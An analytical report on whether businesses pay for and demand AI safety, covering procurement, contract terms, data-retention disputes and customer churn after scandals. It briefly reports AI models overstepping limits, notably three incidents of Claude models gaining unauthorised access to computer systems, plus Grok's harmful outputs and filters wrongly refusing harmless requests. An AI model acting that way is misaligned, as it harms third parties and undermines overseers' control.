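Researchers can get more honest answers by making people pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Participants who bid at least the researchers' cost got the subscription at that cost, and the rest got nothing. Since a bid could not change the price, participants did best by giving their true maximum. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), a study of privacy, participants earned coins they could exchange for dollars, and some risked losing income through a data leak. All of them then named a price for a label that guaranteed no leak in another round.

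Ignorance also explains some of the gap between what people say and what they buy. In Zou's data, users who knew their assistant's training policy had taken more steps to protect their privacy, and this knowledge predicted those steps better than concern did. Clear labels might therefore lead more people to pay. But human review, training and advertising all affect the user directly, whereas paying to reduce external risk would mostly protect other people. Real willingness to pay for that kind of safety is therefore probably lower still.

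### Where safety sells

Anthropic has argued that safety is good for business, and for many kinds of safety this is plausible. A company doesn't want its customer service chatbot to insult customers or invent a refund policy. A bank wants a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document. Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, and one in 2,000 contains a mistake that costs the retailer $50. The mistakes cost $25,000 a year, so a model that made half as many would save $12,500. If the retailer spends $50,000 a year on its current model, it could reasonably pay up to 25% more for the safer one.

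Anthropic's sales are consistent with its argument. It has the largest share of business spending on APIs, and in Zou's survey 34% of Claude's users were on a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's. But Claude's ability could explain these figures just as well. Claude was the main assistant for a third of programming tasks, and programmers have good reason to pay for a model that writes better code. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a large gain in ability, one standard deviation across the models on sale, multiplies a model's share by about fifteen.

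In Zou's survey, 41% of non-users who had heard of Claude put it among their three most trusted assistants, while 54% of ChatGPT's non-users and 60% of Gemini's did so for those products. If a reputation for safety were drawing people to Claude, we would expect its non-users to trust it especially highly. Among Claude's own users the figure was 76%, but the survey does not establish whether people come to trust Claude by using it or whether those who already trust it are more likely to start.

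Measures that reduce only external risk, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, don't have this commercial appeal. A lab can pay for them out of what it earns on reliability. For a lab with $35 billion in yearly sales, about what Anthropic took in over the year to September, $500 million of extra safety work would be only 1.4% of revenue. But this arrangement is fragile, because a rival could match the lab's reliability, skip the pathogen tests and keep the savings.

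### Refusals, usage limits and delays

The safety measures that bother customers most may add nothing to the bill. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for 200,000 requests, and a filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. If each of the 1,000 refusals wastes $2 of staff time, the firm loses $2,000 a month, equivalent to a 20% price increase. At a price elasticity of −0.7, it would cut its use by about 14%, and the lab would not collect a higher price on the rest. A company that tests computer security, or a biology laboratory, would probably run into the filter much more often. Such customers have a reason to ask for fewer limits or look for a vendor with looser ones. A lab can keep more of them by making its filters more precise, or by giving customers wider access after checking their identity and work.

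Customers also resent usage limits. Forrester reported that Anthropic's limits had frustrated many of them. Labs often impose such limits to ration scarce computing power, but the reason may not matter much to a customer whose work has been interrupted.

Delaying a release can cost a lab more than either. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses about 7% of its revenue share each week as newer models arrive, and half of it within twelve weeks. If a lab held back its next model for four weeks of extra testing, its current model would lose about another quarter of its share. The lab would lose as much use by raising its price about 50% if the price elasticity of demand were −0.7, or about 15% if it were −2. The new model could win back some of the lost share, and large businesses switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. Even so, a lab under commercial pressure would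 probably find it easier to spend more on testing than to delay a release.

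## What safety assurances can a business buyer obtain?

A business willing to pay for a safer model still has to find out whether a vendor is selling one. In large companies, several departments examine a product before anyone signs a contract. Suppose an insurance company with 4,000 staff wants to use Claude to summarise 500,000 claims files a year, at a cost of $400,000. The purchase would typically go through seven stages.

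| Stage | Who decides | What can stop the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | The department that wants the tool, with a risk committee | The task or the data is too sensitive |
| Vendor questionnaire | Procurement and security staff | The vendor won't answer, or answers badly |
| Review of certificates and system cards | Security, privacy and legal staff | A certificate is missing or doesn't cover the product |
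| Testing | Engineers and claims staff | The model makes too many mistakes |
| Contract | Lawyers and the finance chief | The vendor insists on keeping data or refuses liability |
| Monitoring | The manager who owns the contract | A leak, a run of errors or a change of terms |
| Renewal | Procurement and the budget holder | The price rises or a rival does better |

Everyone in the middle column is accountable for some kind of loss to the insurer, such as a leak, a fine or an overspent budget. None of them is responsible for asking whether the lab could lose control of a model it is still testing, so the question comes up only if a senior executive or board member insists on it.

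The first stage largely determines how thorough the later ones will be. A tool that tidies up internal emails may need one approval, while one that handles medical records could need six. The law sometimes dictates how a tool is classified. Under the EU AI Act, software that sets prices for people's health insurance counts as high-risk, but software that only summarises claims probably does not.

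A buyer's questionnaire can run to hundreds of questions, mostly on security and privacy. Big vendors publish standard documents so that they don't have to answer each buyer separately. Anthropic, for example, keeps certificates and audit reports on a central site for customers' security, legal and procurement teams.

### What the evidence covers

A buyer's security staff most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on a vendor's controls over its systems and data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The vendor chooses which systems the accountant examines and which topics the report covers besides security, which is compulsory. A good report is decent evidence that the buyer's files won't leak through carelessness, but the accountant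 does not test how the model behaves.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, deals with AI more directly. An auditor certifies that a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments, named people in charge and regular reviews. A lab with a dangerous model could still pass if it had followed its own procedures in assessing and accepting the danger. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so a vendor's claim that it "aligns with" the framework is the vendor's own assessment. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, comes from a company that also arranges insurance for them.

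System cards are the only common documents that deal with external risk at any length. A system card is a report that a lab publishes with a new model, covering tests of whether the model, for example, helps with biological weapons, deceives its users or resists correction. The lab picks the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. The card describes the model at release, but the buyer may use it for a year with different tools and instructions. A card also does not bind the lab as a contract would. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers take the service "as is", and the terms do not list system cards as part of the agreement.

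Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, are more independent, but the lab decides how much access and time they get. So a buyer should ask which version the evaluators tested, for how long, whether they could switch off its safeguards, and whether the lab could edit their findings. Some evaluations follow a failure. Anthropic, for example, said it planned to work with METR on an independent review after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

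The insurer can also run its own tests, but these reliably find only common mistakes. If it checks 1,000 summaries and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 is roughly 0.05). Over 500,000 files a year, that rate would mean 1,500 serious errors. Testing for rare and deliberate misuse is harder still, and the contract may forbid it. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars customers from bypassing its "safety mitigations", so a buyer would need permission to test how easily those mitigations fail.

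### Documents under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has given some buyers a legal right to information. Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data. The documentation must also give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

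This is more than many small firms could have negotiated, but it leaves out most of what someone worried about catastrophe would want. The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to test them for systemic risks, fix what they find and report serious incidents. Evaluation results go in a separate file, set out in Annex XI, which the lab must give to the EU's AI Office on request but need not give to customers. A company that just buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff generally isn't entitled even to the Annex XII documents, because it isn't building an AI system. Our insurer is probably entitled to them if it builds its own claims tool on Claude and operates in the EU.

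### What the standard contracts promise

A buyer's lawyer will usually ask the vendor to keep the buyer's data out of training, pay for legal claims that its product causes, give notice of incidents and of changes to the model, allow audits, suspend the service only for good reason, and let the buyer end the contract if the vendor breaks its promises. The published terms of the three big labs meet some of these requests.

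OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, override its main services agreement wherever the two conflict. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 version of that agreement with one that took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the new version lists a similar liability cap and indemnity. Google's terms cover AI alongside its other cloud products.

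| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer agrees |
| Legal claims the vendor will pay for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, for paid use | Intellectual property, for paid use of listed products |
| Preview products | No indemnity | No indemnity, liability of $1,000 at most | Preview models are not on the indemnified list |
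| Grounds for suspension | Law, breach of terms, preventing harm | Law, breach of terms, security risk, a large rise in costs | Include generative AI safety and abuse |

The second row covers indemnities, which are promises to pay for legal claims that others bring against the customer. All three labs offer one for copyright and similar claims. But under their standard terms, Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer to pay if a model gives a customer's client harmful advice or helps a criminal attack a stranger. The copyright indemnities suggest that labs take on liability when enough buyers worry about the same risk. Copyright was a good candidate for an indemnity because lawsuits were already under way and the labs knew far more than any customer about where the training data came from.

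Even these promises have gaps. OpenAI won't pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters or citation features, or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights. Google Cloud covers only generally available versions of its Gemini models, and its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* class Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as previews. A customer who picks the newest model may give up the indemnity without noticing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the $1,000 limit for its previews.

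For most other losses, Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and it excludes lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If Claude's summaries led our insurer to reject valid claims and the mistake cost $5 million, the insurer could recover at most $400,000, its fees for the previous twelve months. It might recover nothing, because Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for checking the accuracy of outputs. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf.

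Notice of incidents is limited. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on its most capable models, refers to notices of data breaches, which help customers whose own files have leaked. The main commercial terms contain no promise to tell customers that a model has misbehaved elsewhere. A customer who wants to hear about the next case of unauthorised access to computers before the press does would have to negotiate for it.

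OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do or weakened its overall security, but they had only five business days to decide. An update that made the model more useful but less safe would not have given them this right. Customers who left without "cause" also had to pay the rest of any minimum spend immediately, and it was unclear from the agreement whether an update counted as cause. Anthropic's standard terms let customers leave at any time, but this right is less useful to a customer that has separately agreed to a minimum spend.

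Neither lab's main terms allow a customer to send in its own auditors. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI would confidentially supply its latest audit reports at most once a year. European data protection law gives customers a right to audit how a vendor handles personal data on their behalf, but it doesn't cover the lab's safety work.

A vendor can also override a promise it has already made to a buyer. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, to look for misuse spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised not to keep customers' data. Anthropic's terms now state this override explicitly for any model it designates as "covered". Buyers can guard against this by asking for a clause under which negotiated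 promises prevail over later changes to the vendor's online terms.

### Who gets better terms

Small buyers take the standard contract because a special one would cost the lab too much. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a year, which earns the lab about $17,000 at an 85% margin, and wants its own clause on incidents. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $8,000, nearly half of what the lab earns. The lab would then have to remember the clause whenever an incident happened. A lab with thousands of business customers could hardly run its safety work under different promises to each.

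Standard terms give small buyers whatever protections larger ones have won for everybody. Google Cloud put its indemnities in its public terms so that customers would get them automatically. Other benefits depend on a buyer's size or need. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers control over data retention to "qualifying organizations". The labs also set strict terms when they are the buyers. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires its subcontractors to maintain specified safeguards on every system that touches its confidential data.

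A company that buys a model through a cloud provider has less contact with the lab. Its bill, its account manager and often its main contract come from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for these platforms, and the platforms may disclaim responsibility for the model. In a 2024 copy of its terms, *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google refuses all liability for other companies' models that it hosts. A buyer who complains about Claude's safety may therefore be talking to a salesperson who can't change Claude.

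Buying through a cloud provider used to give customers more privacy. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's cloud customers, Anthropic saw how much they used Claude but not their prompts or the answers. The 30-day rule ended this privacy for the covered models because it applies wherever Anthropic offers them. Cloud customers are now directly subject to Anthropic's restrictions but must still send many of their requests through the cloud provider.

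Banks and hospitals can get more assurances than other buyers because the law requires them to. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts. If the service supports a critical or important function, these include rights of inspection and audit, help from the vendor during incidents and a plan for leaving the vendor. Because a bank cannot legally sign without these terms, a vendor that refuses them gives up much of the European financial sector.

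In the US, a hospital generally cannot share patient records with a vendor without a business associate agreement, in which the vendor promises to safeguard the records and report breaches. Anthropic offers such agreements for specified products, including some that run its covered models. The regulations behind these terms are meant to protect depositors, patients and the stability of banks, and they give a hospital no reason to ask how a lab tests for loss of control.

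### When customers bargained together

The clearest known case of business buyers changing a lab's safety measures is Anthropic's decision to drop its 30-day data retention rule. Many regulated companies could not let Anthropic hold their data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that companies including Microsoft restricted their own staff's use of the new models.

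Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the talks included a quarter of the 100 largest US companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked out who would hold the data, who would hold the encryption keys, what automated systems could see and when a person could look at the data.

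The customers got most of what they wanted. Under the new system, Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, but the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic charges nothing extra for this.

Competition probably contributed to Anthropic's change. On August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic announced it, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers could keep using its best models without OpenAI retaining their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Anthropic's customers could complain knowing that a rival offered an alternative, which is when Hirschman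 thought complaints work best. The banks' arguments and OpenAI's announcement are hard to separate as causes of the change.

These customers were asking a lab to relax a safety measure that protected outsiders as well as the customers themselves. They did not object to monitoring itself, and Anthropic says they generally understood its value, but they wanted it in a form that suited their own obligations. The new system may catch misuse nearly as well, particularly when a thief has stolen a company's login and the company wants to know. It is likely to be worse when the culprit is someone the company would rather not expose. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert, though not the content, and can decide whether to act.

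Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with no data retention. This interim arrangement is harder to defend, because Anthropic had argued that no one could reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse without storing data. Anthropic's filters still check requests as they arrive, and the company can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it.

Buyers can also act together in other ways. Many use a shared questionnaire, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's form for cloud vendors or the one universities wrote for companies that sell to them. A vendor can answer once for thousands of customers, and a question added to a widely used form reaches every vendor at the same time. European banking guidelines also let several banks share the cost of a single vendor audit. These questionnaires and audits could cover catastrophic risk, but they grew out of concerns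 about security and privacy and still focus mostly on those.

Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to act together. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred both sides from making public statements about the contract without the other's permission, so a customer that won a good safety clause could not simply tell others to ask for it. Competition law also limits what rivals can agree on, though a shared list of security requirements is much safer legally than a shared position on price.

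### Asking about catastrophe

No business buyer is publicly known to have made a purchase conditional on assurances about catastrophic risk, loss of control or a lab's internal use of its models. Some may have asked for such assurances in private. But the banks and other companies that Anthropic quotes on its new safeguards had a chance to raise these risks with a leading lab, and their published comments concern custody of data, encryption keys, review by their own staff and their duties to clients and regulators.

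A buyer who did want such an assurance would do best to tie it to something anyone can check. "The vendor will develop AI responsibly" gives a lawyer nothing to enforce. A clause about publication might read as follows:

> Before offering Customer a new model, Vendor will publish a risk report on it. The report will give the results of Vendor's tests for assistance with biological and cyber attacks and for loss of control, name any outside evaluators, and state when Vendor's own staff began using the model. If Vendor offers the model without such a report, Customer may end this agreement within 90 days, will owe no further minimum spend and will receive a refund of prepaid fees.

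The remedy is a right to end the contract, because a customer loses no money when a lab doesn't publish a report, so a court would have no damages to award. Accepting the clause would also add little to a big lab's obligations, since California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) already requires large developers to publish a report with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model.

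A lab could comply with the clause and tell the customer almost nothing. It could publish the report an hour before release, leaving no time to read it. The tests might cover an early version that the lab then trained further, or the results might be a single sentence saying that the model raised no significant concerns. An outside evaluator might have had only three days and no access to the model without its safeguards. The lab could also call a much more capable model an update and claim that the clause didn't apply. Internal use is the hardest part, because staff may have worked with the model for months before the report appears, and the customer can't check when they started.

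Tighter wording would close some of these gaps. The clause could require 14 days between report and release, apply to any model with newly trained weights, make the lab publish its test scores, and let the evaluator issue its own statement on the access it had. A senior executive could sign a statement giving the date of first internal use, which would at least make lying about it risky. But every addition makes the lab less willing to agree. If the 14 days delayed a release, the lab's current model would lose roughly another 13% of its revenue share, at the weekly rate that Zhang and colleagues estimated. One insurer spending $400,000 a year could not make that worthwhile for the lab, though a group of large banks might.

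The buyer also has to be able to use its right to leave. A regulated company that needs nine months to switch vendors gains little from a 90-day exit window unless it already has a second vendor approved, and the lab will know this.

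## Do customers leave an AI vendor after a safety scandal?

Customers' right to leave puts pressure on an AI vendor only if they use it, and they would be most likely to use it after a safety scandal. Existing customers may then cancel or buy less, and new buyers may stay away, so that the vendor grows more slowly than its rivals. The vendor may have to offer discounts or agree to stricter terms to keep the customers it has. It may also lose bids it would otherwise have won, though outsiders almost never hear about these.

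Public figures rarely show how many customers leave an AI lab because of a safety scandal. Labs seldom publish the share of customers who leave, and their sales have grown so fast that the growth could hide a substantial loss. If a lab's sales would have grown 50% in a quarter but a scandal reduced them by 5%, they would still grow 42.5%, and outsiders would not know about the missing 7.5 points. Labs also release models and change prices every few weeks, so even a visible drop after a scandal could have another cause.

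### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Holmes, Gardizy and colleagues reported in *OpenAI’s Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google* that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the first weekend. Wahba (2023) reported in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* that others were looking for alternatives by the following Tuesday.

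Few customers seem to have left. OpenAI said it lost none during the crisis, according to an article on achiverai that appears to repost a Wall Street Journal report. Companies were keeping their deals with OpenAI, but some were moving future work to competitors. Walmart's senior leaders reportedly steered their technology staff away from relying on OpenAI, according to Valuetainment. Buyers had already begun to use several vendors, and PYMNTS noted that the crisis reinforced this trend.

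When customers move future work elsewhere, the vendor's sales take a while to change. OpenAI dominated the market in 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic had passed it in Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending on APIs. The crisis may have contributed, but Claude's programming ability is probably a bigger reason. The customers who called Anthropic that weekend were mostly worried that their supplier might collapse. This was a risk to their own businesses, so their reaction is weak evidence that they would leave a lab for endangering the public.

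### Grok and its government customers

In July 2025, xAI's Grok model called itself "MechaHitler" in an antisemitic rant, according to Lawfare. Days later, the Pentagon made awards to xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

xAI did briefly lose one deal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, had planned to include xAI in a set of agreements in August 2025 but dropped it after the rant, Wired reported. The GSA signed xAI in September, letting agencies use Grok for 42 cents, according to ProPublica.

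In August 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for US agencies, to block Grok. Axios (2025) reported that most of the groups opposed many of President Trump's policies but based their case on his order against "woke AI", arguing that Grok was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing. In October, after the GSA deal, they sent a second letter asking OMB to suspend Grok and to say publicly whether anyone had evaluated it against the order's neutrality rules, according to Public Citizen.

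A worse scandal followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when people on the social network X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. In Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (February 2, 2026), the coalition again asked OMB to suspend the model. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argued that the government had a duty to suspend Grok until it had completed a full safety review.

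The government instead expanded access to Grok. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About three million military and civilian workers have access to the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*).

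Several things may explain this. The Pentagon was getting a special version of Grok on a secure platform, so it had little reason to expect that what users did on X would harm its own staff. The women and girls in the photographs were not parties to the contract. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, which gave it a reason to want other suppliers.

Governments elsewhere acted as regulators. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. British and EU regulators opened investigations. X also restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people that January. A ban cuts off even willing customers, so we can't tell from one whether customers would have left on their own. But regulators stated a condition for keeping access, which the US agencies buying Grok did not do, at least in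 public.

Private buyers do not appear to have shunned Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, either. The share of US businesses paying it jumped in 2026, according to Ramp's payment records. Far more of these businesses paid OpenAI or Anthropic, though, and the scandals may have held Grok's share down. Grok's late entry into the business market could explain the gap equally well.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI and incidents involving agents

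In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. Seven more suits followed in November, some from people who said the chatbot had drawn them or their relatives into delusions.

ChatGPT's audience kept growing into 2026, although some people may have left over the lawsuits. The QuitGPT boycott of 2026 had more to do with politics and military work than with the lawsuits.

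The US government expanded its use of OpenAI's products. In September 2026 the GSA signed a 27-month agreement that gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT and charges them by usage (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Agencies had paid $1 under the previous year's deal, so the new terms probably suit OpenAI better. Within a week the government's personnel agency said it would expand its use of AI under the agreement. More than 70% of its staff already used language models, and it kept access to four AI tools (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*), so it could have dropped one fairly easily.

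Incidents with AI agents should worry business buyers more, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer could also break into a customer's. But no large customer appears to have announced it was leaving Anthropic over Claude's three incidents of unauthorised access, though some may have quietly cut their usage.

Customers reacted much more visibly to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, a safety measure that conflicted with their own obligations.

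### Three software companies after failures

Listed software companies publish better figures than AI labs do. SolarWinds sells network management software. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had used that software to get into customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. CrowdStrike sells security software, and on July 19, 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Both failures directly hurt paying customers, who probably had more reason to leave than the customers of a lab whose model harmed strangers.

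| | SolarWinds | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Maintenance renewal rate | Net retention rate |
| Before the failure | 92% | 119% |
| After the failure | 88% (2021) | 112% (January 2025) |
| Later | 93% (2022), 96% (2023) | 115% (January 2026) |

The two measures are not comparable. SolarWinds divides what customers pay to renew maintenance contracts by what they paid before. CrowdStrike divides what all its customers from a year ago spend now by what they spent then, so a figure above 100% means that increased spending by those who stayed more than made up for the loss of those who left.

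After it was hacked, SolarWinds expected its renewal rate to fall to the low or mid 80s in 2021, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The rate fell only from 92% to 88%, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* reported in spring 2021 that only one customer, the email security firm Mimecast, had publicly dropped the company. SolarWinds' largest customer, part of the federal government, renewed and bought more.

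By a rough estimate, SolarWinds lost less in a year from customers who didn't renew than it spent dealing with the breach. Maintenance brought in $479 million in 2021, so a four-point drop in the renewal rate comes to about $19 million a year, less than 3% of the company's revenue of $719 million. SolarWinds told investors that investigating and cleaning up after the attack cost $33.1 million that year, after insurance.

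The later figures make SolarWinds' customer retention look somewhat better than it was. The renewal rate reached 97% in early 2024, but SolarWinds' *Form 10-Q* (2024) shows that the rate is based on money rather than the number of customers, and the company usually raises maintenance prices each year. If customers accounting for 92% of the money renewed at prices 5% higher, the rate would be almost 97%. SolarWinds' calculation also leaves out customers who moved to subscriptions.

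At CrowdStrike, customers mostly stayed but negotiated. The company says its gross retention, which counts only the business it loses, remained high. Net retention fell from 119% to 112%, according to the data firm Latka. CrowdStrike had about $3.44 billion in yearly subscriptions in January 2024, so the seven-point drop amounts to about $240 million. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since growth among existing customers often slows as a company gets bigger.

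CrowdStrike also offered customers compensation packages that included discounts, extra products, flexible payment and longer subscriptions. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, the company describes longer sales cycles and delayed purchases, and says it can't reasonably quantify the exact effect of the outage. Yearly subscription revenue was growing by 20% one year after the outage and by 25% two years after it.

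Microsoft may even have gained from its failures. In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into its email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A government review board found the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, according to Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. In the financial year that began that July, Microsoft's revenue rose 16%, according to its *Earnings Release FY24 Q4*, and revenue from its Azure cloud services rose 30%. Microsoft does not publish retention figures for the customers whose email the hackers read, so these totals could hide a small loss of customers.

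The Pentagon responded by buying more security from Microsoft. In 2024 it drafted a memo ordering all parts of the department to start upgrading to Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences, which include extra security tools, Axios reported. In September 2025 the GSA (2025) announced a new government-wide agreement with Microsoft, which it expected to save taxpayers more than $3 billion in the first year.

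Something similar had happened after the SolarWinds attack, in which the hackers also exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. ProPublica found that Microsoft offered agencies free security upgrades for up to a year and consultants to install them. Agencies then found it too costly to switch, and many began paying for a licence that cost nearly 60% more than their old one. Microsoft told ProPublica that it was answering an urgent White House request and that agencies were free to choose other vendors.

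### Why so few customers leave

Microsoft is the clearest case of a vendor with few substitutes. A department that uses its software for email, documents and logins would struggle to replace them all because of one breach. The government approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though federal reviewers wrote in late 2024 that they lacked confidence in its security, according to a ProPublica report quoted in Schneier's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*.

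OpenAI was in a fairly strong position of this kind in 2023, when no rival had a model as good as GPT-4. The explanation fits 2026 less well, because about half of the businesses in Ramp's data that buy AI already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they often have a tolerable replacement. But customers may not see any replacement as safer. Someone who leaves OpenAI because ChatGPT encouraged delusions has no guarantee that the next chatbot won't do the same.

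Contracts explain some of the delay at software companies. CrowdStrike's subscriptions generally run for one to three years, which kept many angry customers from leaving in the summer of 2024. If contracts were all that kept them, a wave of departures should have followed as the contracts ended. Two years after the outage, when all the one-year and two-year contracts from before it should have expired, CrowdStrike reported that both gross and net retention had risen. The longer subscriptions it offered customers as compensation will have postponed some decisions, but probably not enough to hide a mass departure. Contracts matter even less at Anthropic, because most of its customers pay by usage and can cut back at once.

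A more comforting explanation is that customers stay because vendors fix the fault. Customers have little reason to leave over a problem the vendor has solved, and a vendor that has just had a disaster may be more careful than its rivals. After the attack, SolarWinds planned to spend $20 million to $25 million a year on security, and its chief executive said customers' questions shifted from what had happened to what the company had learned. OpenAI's crisis was over in days. But this doesn't easily explain why US agencies kept Grok, which produced sexualised images only months after its antisemitic outputs.

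AI vendors probably keep their customers mainly because other people bear the harm. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike failed their own customers and still lost only a few percent of their business. A company that uses ChatGPT to write marketing copy does not suffer when a teenager comes to harm after talking to it at home, so it has even less reason to leave than CrowdStrike's customers had, apart from conscience and the embarrassment of being linked with the vendor. Companies that sell to families may feel that embarrassment strongly, but none of the figures here separate them from other buyers.

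### Costs among new buyers

Retention figures don't count companies that decided against buying in the first place. Reputation should matter more to new buyers than to existing customers, because new buyers can choose another brand without paying to replace software they already run. Sales at SolarWinds, a network software vendor, are consistent with this. In the first quarter after its breach became public, sales of new licences fell 32.7%, from $37 million to $24.9 million, while maintenance revenue from existing customers rose.

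Part of that fall had other causes. SolarWinds was moving customers from one-off licences to subscriptions, and licence sales had been declining since before the breach. In the third quarter of 2021 they were down 26%. SolarWinds attributed about 11 points of this to the move to subscriptions and the other 15 or so to the breach and the Covid pandemic combined. By the fourth quarter the fall was only 2%, and the move to subscriptions could account for all of it. New buyers may have stayed away for most of a year, but there is little sign in these figures that they stayed away for longer.

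CrowdStrike's new business also recovered. In the quarter to July 2026, it added a record amount of yearly revenue from new customers. Any new buyers it lost to competitors in 2024 may still be with them, because switching costs discourage those buyers from leaving, just as they discourage CrowdStrike's own customers.

AI labs may be more vulnerable to lost sales after a scandal than software companies, because so much of their future revenue depends on businesses that have not yet bought or have only started. Winning the first big contract after a scandal may matter more than avoiding cancellations. The GSA's refusal of Grok in August 2025 could have become a lost sale of this kind, but the agency reversed its decision within weeks.

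### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would track individual customers of both the affected lab and its rivals before and after an incident. Suppose a lab normally loses 3% of its business customers a month but loses 4.2% in the month after a scandal. If rivals' losses rise from 3% to 3.3% in the same month, perhaps because companies are cutting AI budgets, the scandal's estimated effect is 0.9 percentage points. This would understate the damage if the scandal also drove customers away from the rivals.

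For a lab with 10,000 customers and a monthly loss rate of 3%, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.17 percentage points, so a jump of 0.9 points would stand out. Among Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers, chance would typically move it by about 1.1 points, so the same jump would be indistinguishable from chance. Losing these customers would hurt most, and to study why they left, researchers would need daily spending figures, contract changes and interviews with the people who decided whether to stay.

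Ramp already has monthly payment records that could support the first comparison, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter can track daily changes in use. Researchers could use the same records to test the explanations against each other. If customers stay because they lack substitutes, those who already pay two labs should cut back more after a scandal than those who pay one. If they stay because of contracts, departures should cluster around renewal dates, which only the labs and their customers know. If they care mainly about harm to themselves, a leak of customers' files should drive away far more of them than an equally well-known harm to other people.

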